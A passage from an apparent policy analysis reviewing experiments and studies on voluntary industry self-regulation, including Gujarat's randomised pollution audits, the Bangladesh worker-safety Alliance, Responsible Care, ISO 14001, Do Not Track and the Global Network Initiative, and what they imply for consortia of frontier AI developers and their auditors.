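Overall, participants who had the option to form an organisation contributed an average of 10.6 points, compared with 5.0 among those who played without it. In the second version the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups in that version that had the option but failed to agree contributed only 8.5 points. The failed attempt may have made players less willing to contribute, though these groups may also have been less cooperative to begin with.

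The experiment suggests that AI developers that would gain from a small coalition might still refuse to join if their rivals could benefit without doing any of the work. This is a reason for wide membership that the models mostly leave out. Competition for customers, which was not part of the game, would make refusal more likely. But participants earned only about €24 each on average, and a company answerable to its investors may be less willing to give up a large profit because the terms are unfair.

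The experiment provides little evidence about how strict a rule should be, because its only rule required members to contribute everything and the software made them do it. In a further check with 52 participants, members could break the rule but lost points if they did. They learned more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same. Nobody in either version could cheat without being caught.

Demanding institutions don't always attract wide membership in the laboratory either. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined when the rules made members take full account of how their contributions benefited one another. This doesn't show that a milder rule would have attracted more players.

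### Who pays the auditor

Outside the laboratory, a consortium needs someone to check whether members comply, and in many industries the firm being audited chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire auditors, who took pollution readings three times a year and reported them to the state's pollution regulator.

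The existing rules included several safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certification for inaccurate reports. But a plant could choose an auditor it expected to be lenient and make payment depend on the result. An auditor that reported a violation risked losing the client, while one with a reputation for leniency could attract more business.

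The arrangement also rewarded auditors for doing less work. If both sides expected a clean report, there was little point in paying a laboratory to analyse samples. Plants under the existing system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often weren't taking all the required readings.

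The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings.
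- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'.

To measure the auditors' honesty, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler emissions, but the engineers found that only 41 percent were. Auditors also reported a suspiciously high share of plants just under the limit, with 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent in the engineers' readings.

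Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so more honest firms signing up for the new work can't fully explain the improvement.

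Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

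The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mostly from plants far above it. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It did use those penalties, and had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. An AI consortium could copy the audits and still see little change if nobody acted on the results.

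The experiment also doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee might do little without repeat readings, because a plant could still pay the auditor privately for a clean report. An AI consortium that paid its auditors from a common fund and changed nothing else would adopt only part of the system that worked in Gujarat.

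Much of this should apply to AI, including to the auditors that signers of the Trump administration's accord agreed to hire. The conflict of interest could be even worse there. Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of plants in the first year, so an auditor that lost one client could look for others. A company that specialises in testing frontier models has only a handful of possible clients, and losing one could cost it a large part of its income. Random assignment would also be less useful with fewer auditors, particularly if some already do other work for a developer.

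Checking an AI evaluation also differs from checking a pollution audit. The engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. An AI consortium could repeat a test more exactly by having a second team run it on the same saved version of a model. But pollution auditors had a fixed list of pollutants and legal limits, while AI evaluators often have to decide what to test and how demanding to make the test. Repeating a test that was too easy would not reveal the problem, because both teams could get identical results. The consortium would therefore also need someone independent to choose the tests.

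### When a consortium binds its suppliers

In Gujarat, a state regulator backed the audits. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports a trial in Bangladesh in which a consortium of companies, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, did the enforcing. Its 29 members were clothing buyers and retailers, including Walmart and Target. They had committed to making their suppliers obey a law that required safety committees of workers and managers.

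Bangladesh introduced the requirement after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013, but many factories ignored it. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that only 210 of 1,549 factories under government oversight had formed a committee by mid-2017. A year earlier, only 20 percent of the factories in Boudreau's sample had complied. Boudreau (2021), an earlier version of the study, notes that factory owners fiercely opposed the requirement.

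Boudreau randomly chose 41 of 84 supplier factories in which the Alliance would enforce the law. The Alliance monitored those factories intensively for six months of the roughly ten-month trial. Compliance rose significantly. VoxDev's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws*, a summary of the research, describes the resulting improvement in safety indicators as small but statistically significant. Columbia Business School's *Improving workplace safety* reports no detectable loss of factory efficiency, although a trial with 84 factories could miss a modest one.

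This is good evidence that a company consortium can impose a constraint. The factories did something their owners had resisted, the Alliance checked that they had, and the random comparison makes it unlikely that they would have done it anyway. But Walmart and Target were enforcing a duty on factories that depended on them for orders. The trial didn't test whether the Alliance could make these powerful members do anything costly themselves. The government had also already written the rule, so the buyers had no chance to weaken it during drafting.

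The closest equivalent in AI would be a group of developers that required their data-labelling contractors to meet safety standards. They could probably enforce such a rule because contractors need the work, but it would not apply to the developers' own models. Binding developers would take a consortium of organisations they depend on, such as large customers or providers of computing power. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power to other AI companies but also develop AI models themselves. Any strict condition they imposed on their computing customers could look like an attempt to hold back competitors, and they might not impose it on their own laboratories.

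### Voluntary action and demand for laws

A consortium's rules can also affect its members indirectly, by making a law less likely, as the models of regulatory threat predict. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this prediction in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, with experiments that measured how voters, activists and government officials, who each demand environmental regulation, responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes.

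Even fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. Activists and government officials also became less inclined to seek it. The activists' response is more surprising, since they might have been expected to see through a modest offer. The officials' response matters because companies often deal with officials directly and may not need to persuade the public.

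The effects were strongest when a whole industry took part, which makes wide membership look less attractive. A consortium that includes every frontier developer gives voters and officials the most reason to think that a law is unnecessary. If its rules are mild, the public could end up with less protection than if the consortium had not formed.

It is less clear that people would respond to AI companies in the same way. Malhotra and colleagues reached activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation organisation, whose supporters may differ from people who campaign about AI. Changing someone's views about regulation also does not by itself change the law, which depends on lobbying, elections and the other demands on legislators.

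Voluntary action can also have the opposite effect. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler found in two studies that announcements of new corporate practices could increase public support for legislation, depending on people's political orientation. One explanation is that an announcement alerts people to a problem they hadn't thought needed a law. This could easily happen with AI. Someone who reads that developers have promised to test whether their models help with biological weapons may learn for the first time that the companies consider this a risk.

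The two sets of results conflict mainly over the general public. Dana and Nadler's result is therefore a reason to doubt that voluntary commitments would always reassure voters, but it doesn't undermine the findings about activists and officials.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether voluntary commitments by AI companies reduce demand for AI regulation. In the closest study, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans different messages about AI's environmental impact. Positive messages made people more optimistic about that impact and less supportive of AI regulation. Voluntary commitments may not have the same effect, because people may trust a company's promise more or less than a message about AI's benefits.

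Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries to choose between regulatory arrangements whose features varied at random. On average, people preferred government authority to private authority, though the results differed in Brazil, India and South Africa. Many people would therefore start out sceptical of an industry body. But people who prefer government in the abstract could still lose interest in a new law once companies announce that they have dealt with the problem.

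### Testing the same ideas on AI consortia

In both field experiments, the firms that changed their behavior faced an outside party with power over them. The regulator in Gujarat could cut off a plant's electricity, and the buyers in Bangladesh could take their orders elsewhere. In the Amsterdam game, the software did the enforcing. None of the experiments tested whether a group of powerful companies can make one of its own members comply, which a consortium of frontier developers would have to do unless a government or the developers' customers helped.

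A consortium could test that by randomising individual model releases. Randomising whole companies would be difficult because there are so few of them. Suppose six members each release four models in a year. For 12 of the 24 releases, the consortium would choose the evaluator at random and pay it from a common fund. For the other 12, the developer would choose and pay its own evaluator. A separate team would repeat a sample of the tests from both groups. A gap as large as the one in Gujarat might show up within a few years, though a small one probably would not.

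The effect on demand for laws would be easier to study. Researchers could tell some people that no developer had made a safety commitment, others that half had, and others that all had, then ask each group what it wanted from government. They could also vary whether the commitment included outside audits. This study would not need any company's cooperation, whereas the trial of evaluators would need the consent of developers, who might prefer to keep choosing their own evaluators.

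## Measured effects of voluntary programmes in other industries

Companies rarely let researchers randomise who joins a consortium, so most of the evidence on voluntary programmes comes from comparing members with non-members. Much of this evidence concerns the US chemical industry, whose main trade association made every member follow a safety and environmental code. More than a thousand other chemical companies never joined, and federal law required the larger plants in both groups to report their toxic emissions each year.

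### Why members and non-members differ

A selection effect can make a useless programme look good. Suppose a programme changes nothing, but the companies that join were already planning to install better filters. Members might cut their pollution by 10 percent while non-members cut theirs by 4 percent, and the programme would seem to have caused the difference. If the same programme instead attracted companies with old plants that are hard to clean up, members might cut only 2 percent, and the programme would look harmful. Selection can also hide a real benefit. If the companies with old plants would have cut nothing on their own, the programme caused the 2 percent cut but would still look harmful because non-members cut more.

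Companies with poor records have good reasons to join. They have the most to learn from other members, and regulators and campaigners are more likely to target them. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe membership as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a company can cite the code as evidence that it took care. Companies with good records may join to show customers that they are cleaner, as the club model predicts.

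Selection also affects which industries have programmes. Jennifer Nash observes that US trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. An industry with a code could therefore look worse than one without a code, even if the code helped.

Researchers have several ways to deal with selection among companies. They can compare members with non-members of the same size and line of business, though this adjusts only for differences they can measure. They can follow the same company before and after it joins, but it may have joined because something else was changing. Or they can look for an instrument, something that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect its pollution, although good instruments are hard to find.

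### Responsible Care before outside audits

The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation.

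The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes, which together included more than 100 management practices. The codes listed areas for companies to work on but didn't set a level of performance. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

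Enforcement was also weak. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each member company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox took emissions figures from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then scored each facility by how much more or less it emitted than they would expect for its size and line of business. Their main measure was how much that score improved each year.

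Firms were more likely to be members if they were larger, polluted more than others in their line of business, worked in a dirtier line of business, or had names or brands that business students recognised. Membership was therefore more common among the companies with the most to gain from a better public image.

After adjusting for these differences, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year on their scale, or about a ninth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement. They then compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between firms. The estimate was still negative, but it could have been due to chance. It also depended on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about the large companies that were members throughout.

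The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50 percent in these years. King and Lenox compared the period from 1990 to 1996 with the three years before it. The yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among companies outside Responsible Care, but by only about 2 among members. The programme may have drawn attention to non-members and put pressure on them to improve. If so, it did some good, even though a comparison with non-members would make it look like a failure.

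Members and non-members may also have reported their emissions differently. If members counted more carefully, they would look dirtier compared with non-members than they really were. King and Lenox acknowledge this problem, though a lasting difference in reporting would matter less when they compared each firm with itself over time.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to deal with selection more directly. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their study, covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies joined Responsible Care with all their plants, so pressure on one plant could bring in the others. If local regulators push Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. That pressure does not directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so it can serve as an instrument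 for the Louisiana plant's membership.

This reasoning fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then uses it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used other instruments, such as whether a company belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began. The different instruments gave reasonably consistent results in a statistical test, but no test can prove that an instrument is valid.

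Correcting for selection reduced the estimated increase in air pollution per employee associated with membership from roughly 20 percent to between 3 and 5 percent. The smaller estimate could have been due to chance. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from which companies joined. For their main specification, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger gave a range from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

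The final version, published in 2013, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants from 1,759 firms over the same years. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent and its pollution per employee by 15.1 percent. The average plant in the sample cut pollution by 4 percent a year, so the first figure is equivalent to losing about four years of progress. Both versions suggest that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution on average, but they differ on whether it increased pollution, so the evidence that it achieved little is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

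The effect also varied between plants. In the early version, the programme worked better at plants that had been polluting more. Cleaner plants were more likely to become dirtier after joining, perhaps because membership already gave them the reputation they wanted. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a statistically significant reduction in pollution at only about 1 percent of participating plants.

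The results for accidents are more favorable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same period and found evidence that participation improved safety. One reason for the difference may be that members had their own reasons to follow the safety advice. An explosion damages a company's own plant and stops production, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. AI companies might similarly adopt a consortium's advice on preventing the theft of their models while doing little about risks that fall mainly on the public.

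### What changed when audits became compulsory

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that members would need third-party certification. The industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King's article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

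The association also had other reasons to act. Quality Digest reports that 87 percent of Responsible Care went beyond US regulation in 1988, but only 25 percent did by 2002. The government had made most of the programme compulsory for everyone. A member that followed the remaining rules perfectly would have done little more than a law-abiding company outside the programme.

Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Independent, accredited firms audited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and the company had to renew its certificate every three years. If the earlier results were mainly due to self-assessment, members should have started to improve faster than non-members once the audits began.

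Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested whether certification reduced emissions, using data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at non-members over the same period, and used instrumental variables to address selection bias. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, and this result held under several sets of assumptions.

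The apparent effect of a voluntary programme can depend on whether emissions cuts are measured in pounds or as percentages. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), a draft study covering 935 plants, reports a simple comparison in which the gap between members and non-members narrowed by about 58,000 pounds of air emissions per plant. But members had started out with higher emissions. If one plant cuts its emissions from 200,000 pounds to 150,000 and another cuts them from 100,000 to 75,000, the gap narrows by 25,000 pounds even though both have cut by 25 percent. When Vidovic and colleagues compared rates of decline, the apparent benefit disappeared.

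In some of the draft's estimates, members did better in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have taken several years to work, although the recession could also have affected members and non-members differently. The draft also left out plants that joined or left the programme. If some poor performers left to avoid an audit, certification could have made the label more reliable without changing conditions at any plant that stayed, and the study would have missed this.

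Certification had no clear effect on accidents either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant change in how often accidents happened or how severe they were (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement.

The three main estimates for Responsible Care measure different things, which makes them easier to reconcile. King and Lenox measured how quickly members improved, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured how much membership changed a plant's pollution, and Vidovic and colleagues measured what certification added for companies that were already members. Membership could have been worthwhile even if certification added nothing, but the two earlier studies give little reason to think it was.

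The audits may have failed because they checked only whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. The programme didn't limit emissions, so a company could pass while polluting as much as before. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, auditors measured pollution and a regulator could punish the worst plants. An AI consortium would have the same weakness as Responsible Care if its auditors checked only that a developer had a risk-management process and never tested the developer's models.

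### Better results for ISO 14001

The evidence on ISO 14001 weakens the case that checking a management system is useless. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment, and outside auditors certify companies against it. Like Responsible Care, it sets no specific limits on pollution. The American Chemistry Council modelled its certification on ISO 14001, and a member could satisfy both with a single audit.

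Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, studied more than 3,000 facilities that the US Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Facilities certified to ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after Potoski and Prakash accounted for each facility's past emissions and violations and tried to correct for differences between facilities that chose to join and those that didn't. They call the standard a "weak sword" because its monitoring and sanctions are limited. In a companion paper on nearly 3,700 facilities, they found that certified facilities also complied with the law better than they would have without certification.

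Michael Toffel reached a similar conclusion in *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, which covers thousands of US manufacturing facilities. ISO 14001 attracted companies that were already performing better than others, and those companies improved further after adopting it. Only the later improvement is an effect of the standard, so simply comparing adopters with non-adopters would overstate that effect.

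ISO 14001 and Responsible Care therefore attracted opposite kinds of company. Responsible Care suffered from what economists call adverse selection, in which a programme that can't keep out poor performers attracts too many of them. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) treats adverse selection as one of the main challenges to self-regulation, along with free riding and moral hazard (shirking). He draws partly on a comparison of four trade-association programmes that he and Nash published in 2003.

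Sanctions can reduce adverse selection by making membership less attractive to companies that don't intend to comply. Outside audits can have a similar effect, since a company that expects to fail has less reason to apply. But the contrast between the two programmes may also have other causes. For example, companies chose ISO 14001 by itself, while Responsible Care came with membership of a trade association that offered lobbying and other benefits, so a company could join for the lobbying and accept the code as a condition of membership.

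This difference may also explain why similar audits had different results. A company that seeks ISO 14001 certification has often already decided to improve, and the standard may help it do so. The American Chemistry Council made certification compulsory for all its members, including those with no plans to improve. If so, a management standard mainly helps willing companies, and an AI consortium could not rely on one to constrain a reluctant developer.

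The favorable studies may also have failed to fully remove the effect of selection. A manager who cares about the environment may both seek certification and buy cleaner equipment, and emissions data don't record what managers care about. Vidovic and colleagues note that some early research on ISO 14001 had no uncertified companies for comparison, or relied on surveys answered by people who had probably helped decide to adopt the standard. They also cite King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), who found that certification was associated with slightly less improvement in emissions. The evidence for ISO 14001 is better than that for Responsible Care, but it is mixed.

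### What the pooled evidence shows

Because individual programmes may be unusual, Darnall and Sides (2008) conducted a meta-analysis of earlier studies covering more than 30,000 firms. According to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a trade press report, companies in voluntary environmental programmes did worse than non-participants. The US Environmental Protection Agency had spent $69 million on such programmes the year before, or 1.6 percent of its budget.

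A meta-analysis reduces chance errors but doesn't remove a bias the original studies share. If more polluting companies tended to join the programmes and the studies didn't fully correct for this, the combined result would make the programmes look worse than they were. The pooled figure is therefore better evidence against a large average benefit than it is evidence of harm. We also can't infer from an average across many programmes what a strict one would achieve.

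Few studies of certification for goods such as crops and timber deal well with selection. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* reviewed the research and identified 37 relevant studies, of which only 14 used methods likely to give credible results. Six of those 14 found environmental or socioeconomic benefits. Some certification schemes therefore seem to work, but labelling and auditing do not guarantee benefits.

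King, in his article for the Tuck School, concluded from this kind of research that effective programmes use pressure from government or campaign groups to discipline members, have clear and impartial checks on compliance, and give members a forum to discuss and change the rules. Responsible Care introduced checks in 2005, but they were checks on a management system, and the association still had to supply most of the discipline itself.

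### How far the results apply to AI

The chemical studies were possible because US law already required chemical plants to report their emissions, whether they were members or non-members. A plant had to report if it had at least ten full-time employees and either made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. King and Lenox remark that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

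Many AI risks have no measure equivalent to pounds of chemicals released. Researchers can count how often a model gives dangerous answers in a test, but developers use different tests and change them as models improve. A developer that looks harder for dangerous behavior will tend to find more of it. If a consortium required its members to search more thoroughly, their models could appear to become more dangerous after they joined, just as careful reporting could have made members of Responsible Care appear to pollute more.

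Common reporting rules would help with this, provided they also covered companies outside the consortium. Ideally, they would start before the consortium's own rules took effect. King and Lenox had three years of emissions data from before Responsible Care began, so they could see whether members' and non-members' emissions were already following different trends.

The small number of frontier developers is harder to overcome. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, so one company's unusual year had little effect on the average. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so a single delayed release or change of leadership could alter the result for the whole group. Comparisons between its members and other AI companies therefore have to rely more on the details of what each company did than on statistics.

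Self-regulation could also work better in an industry with few firms than it did in chemicals. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's research on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body he considered highly successful. It had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator could punish companies that failed to cooperate. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely and no regulator has comparable power over all of them.

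Even with good data, improvement would not show that a company's safeguards were adequate. Most of these studies measured whether members polluted less than before or less than other companies, not whether the remaining pollution was safe. Suppose a new safeguard reduces the share of attempts in which a model gives useful help with a biological weapon from 10 percent to 5 percent. Halving the measured risk would be a remarkable success by the standards of the chemical studies, but one attempt in twenty would still succeed, and an attacker could keep trying.

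## Case histories of voluntary forums with dominant members

Histories of individual bodies can show how members of a voluntary programme bargained over its rules and why a reluctant company gave way. Emissions data can show only whether the members changed. Four voluntary bodies dealt with web tracking, government surveillance, garment factories and nuclear power, and none could achieve much unless large companies accepted its rules.

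### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that let people ask websites not to track them across the internet. When switched on, it added a short signal to each page request. The signal did not block anything, so it worked only if the companies that received it changed their behavior, and someone had to decide what those changes should be.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, took on the job of writing a Do Not Track standard in 2011. Ten consumer groups had proposed a national Do Not Track list in 2007, and staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, had urged companies in 2009 to give people a choice about data collection. Almost a hundred people attended a preparatory workshop at Princeton, according to W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), and the working group first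 met in September 2011.

The group was broad, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Yahoo, Adobe and Mozilla, as well as advertising associations, consumer groups and academics. But joining cost money. In *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, a case study based on interviews with participants, Tene and Hughes (2014) suggest that the cost may have skewed the group toward organisations with more resources.

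The companies also faced a regulatory threat. At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which runs the US advertising industry's self-regulatory programme, announced it would start work on honouring browser signals and expected to finish within nine months. The next month the FTC asked for a system that would cover every company that tracks people, be enforceable, and limit both data collection and targeted advertising.

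No single company controlled the agenda, but the advertisers had plenty of influence over what the group discussed. Peter Swire, a law professor who became co-chair in November 2012, met the leaders of each association in the DAA. The group spent far more time on the DAA's text than on any other proposal, and consumer advocates complained about this. The advertisers could not dictate the text, but any finished standard would need their cooperation.

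The group disagreed mainly over what "tracking" meant. Advertisers mostly understood Do Not Track as "do not target", while consumer groups and the FTC wanted it to mean "do not collect". For example, if someone read an article about diabetes on a news site, the first interpretation would allow an advertising network to record the visit but not to use it to show that person advertisements for glucose monitors. Under the second, the network couldn't record the visit at all.

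Several compromises failed. In June 2012 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), Mozilla and researchers at Stanford proposed letting advertisers target people in groups of at least 1,024, using cookies too coarse to identify anyone. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but insisted on keeping a unique identifier for each browser. The industry in turn offered to strip detailed page addresses from the data it used for marketing, but wanted to keep them for security, billing and auditing. One industry representative said accounting law could require detailed records for up to seven years. Consumer advocates concluded that the companies would still hold almost everything.

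The cost of the rule also rose while the group was negotiating. In May 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. The group agreed in June that browsers should send it only when a user chose to, but browser add-ons, antivirus programs and Wi-Fi routers could also switch it on. By July 2013, according to the general counsel of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the Bureau's members were receiving the signal from 20 to 25 percent of users and expected the share to approach 50 percent. He told the group that treating the signal as an opt-out, which the industry had earlier been willing to do, was "no longer tenable".

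If an advertising network has 100 million users and earns an extra $2 a year from each one it can track, an opt-out that 2 percent of them use costs it $4 million a year. If 50 percent use it, the cost is $100 million. In the coalition models, each firm's burden is known when it joins, but here the advertisers accepted a rule in principle and withdrew their support when it became expensive. An AI developer could likewise agree to delay any model that failed a safety test, then withdraw its support if its models began to fail often.

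The DAA responded with a milder proposal. Companies would have kept fewer records of the specific pages a person visited but could still have collected presumed interests, such as "interested in travel" (Perkins Coie, *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track*, 2013). The co-chairs rejected this proposal as the basis for further drafting in July 2013. One of their criteria was that the standard should significantly change existing practice, which is close to asking whether it would constrain companies.

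Members then began to leave. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and invited expert, resigned because he saw no viable way to reach consensus, and Swire stepped down as co-chair. The DAA withdrew in September. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), complained in a letter to W3C that after two years the group had not defined tracking or the harm it wanted to prevent, and he accused Swire of discarding the proper procedure. Swire (2013) replied that people who lose on substance often blame the procedure. He no longer saw a workable way to reach a standard that both sides would actively support.

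Mayer had also criticised the procedure, so the DAA's complaint had some basis. But clearer voting rules wouldn't have made the advertisers willing to give up the data. The industry was also not united about leaving, since some of the DAA's member associations stayed in the group, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*.

The remaining members did finish a rule. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) defines tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. A site a person chose to visit could go on collecting data and personalising its pages. An advertising network embedded in that site could not build a record of the person across sites without their consent. It could still use data that no longer identified anyone, and collect what it needed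 to bill advertisers, limit how often someone saw an advertisement, fix errors and protect security.

Following this rule would have cost many advertising networks a good deal, but a company could decline to follow it. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the companion document on the signal, did not require recipients to comply with a user's preference. W3C had no auditors or penalties. A company that falsely claimed to follow the rule might have faced an FTC case for deception, so making no claim was safest.

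By 2018 all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal, as W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) records. Few websites responded to it. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded", according to Jia's announcement (2019). Apple removed the setting from Safari the following month. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) points out that the setting could even help companies to recognise a browser, since it was one more characteristic that distinguished that browser from others.

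Tene and Hughes think that Microsoft's decision may have ended a process that was already stagnant. Their study, published five years before the group closed, focuses on procedure and draws on a handful of interviews. A fuller explanation would include the threat of regulation, which faded when Congress passed no law. A later signal called Global Privacy Control works in much the same way as Do Not Track, but California law requires businesses to honour it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle California's claims, including that it had ignored the signal.

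### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) asks companies to resist governments that want to censor the internet or obtain users' data. This is sometimes in the companies' commercial interest, whereas honoring Do Not Track meant giving up revenue. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo formed GNI in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics. Yahoo in particular had faced fierce criticism for giving Chinese authorities information they used to imprison a journalist. Facebook joined later.

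Companies hold half the seats on GNI's board, and the other three groups share the rest. If the companies vote together, they can block a stricter rule but can't pass a weaker one alone. GNI's principles require members to read government demands narrowly, to challenge those that appear unlawful and to consider human rights before they enter a new market. These duties mostly govern how a company decides, so a company that follows them can still hand over the data a government demands.

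Each company periodically chooses a GNI-accredited assessor to examine its policies, interview staff and study a sample of past cases. GNI's board then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to implement the principles and is improving over time. But a company may withhold privileged material and anything the law forbids it to disclose, so assessors might not see the demands that matter most.

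That limit became a serious problem in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much data the US National Security Agency was collecting from internet companies. EFF, which had helped negotiate GNI's creation, resigned that October. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) still praised the exchange of knowledge between companies and other members. But it said in a press release that it no longer believed the companies could speak freely about their own privacy and security systems. It also doubted that even an independent audit would uncover weaknesses a government had secretly created.

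An AI consortium could run into the same problem with military and intelligence work. A developer might give assessors full access to its consumer products but be legally barred from discussing a classified version of the same model. The assessors could then publish an accurate report that left out the most dangerous use.

Other critics followed EFF in leaving GNI. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) describes a year of efforts to strengthen the organisation before the centre left. Human Rights in China, a founding member, left that July, and HRIC (2016) stressed the need for meaningful compliance and rigorous accountability. Advertisers had withdrawn from the Do Not Track group because the rule might become too strict, whereas the members who left GNI wanted stricter rules. Each GNI departure reduced the companies' credibility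 somewhat but did not oblige them to do anything.

A company that fails its assessment could face a special review and eventually lose its membership. GNI's board passed Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in the first full round of assessments, reported in 2014, and all 11 companies in the 2018–2019 round. As in Downs and colleagues' orchestra example, these perfect results could simply mean that "good faith" was easy to demonstrate.

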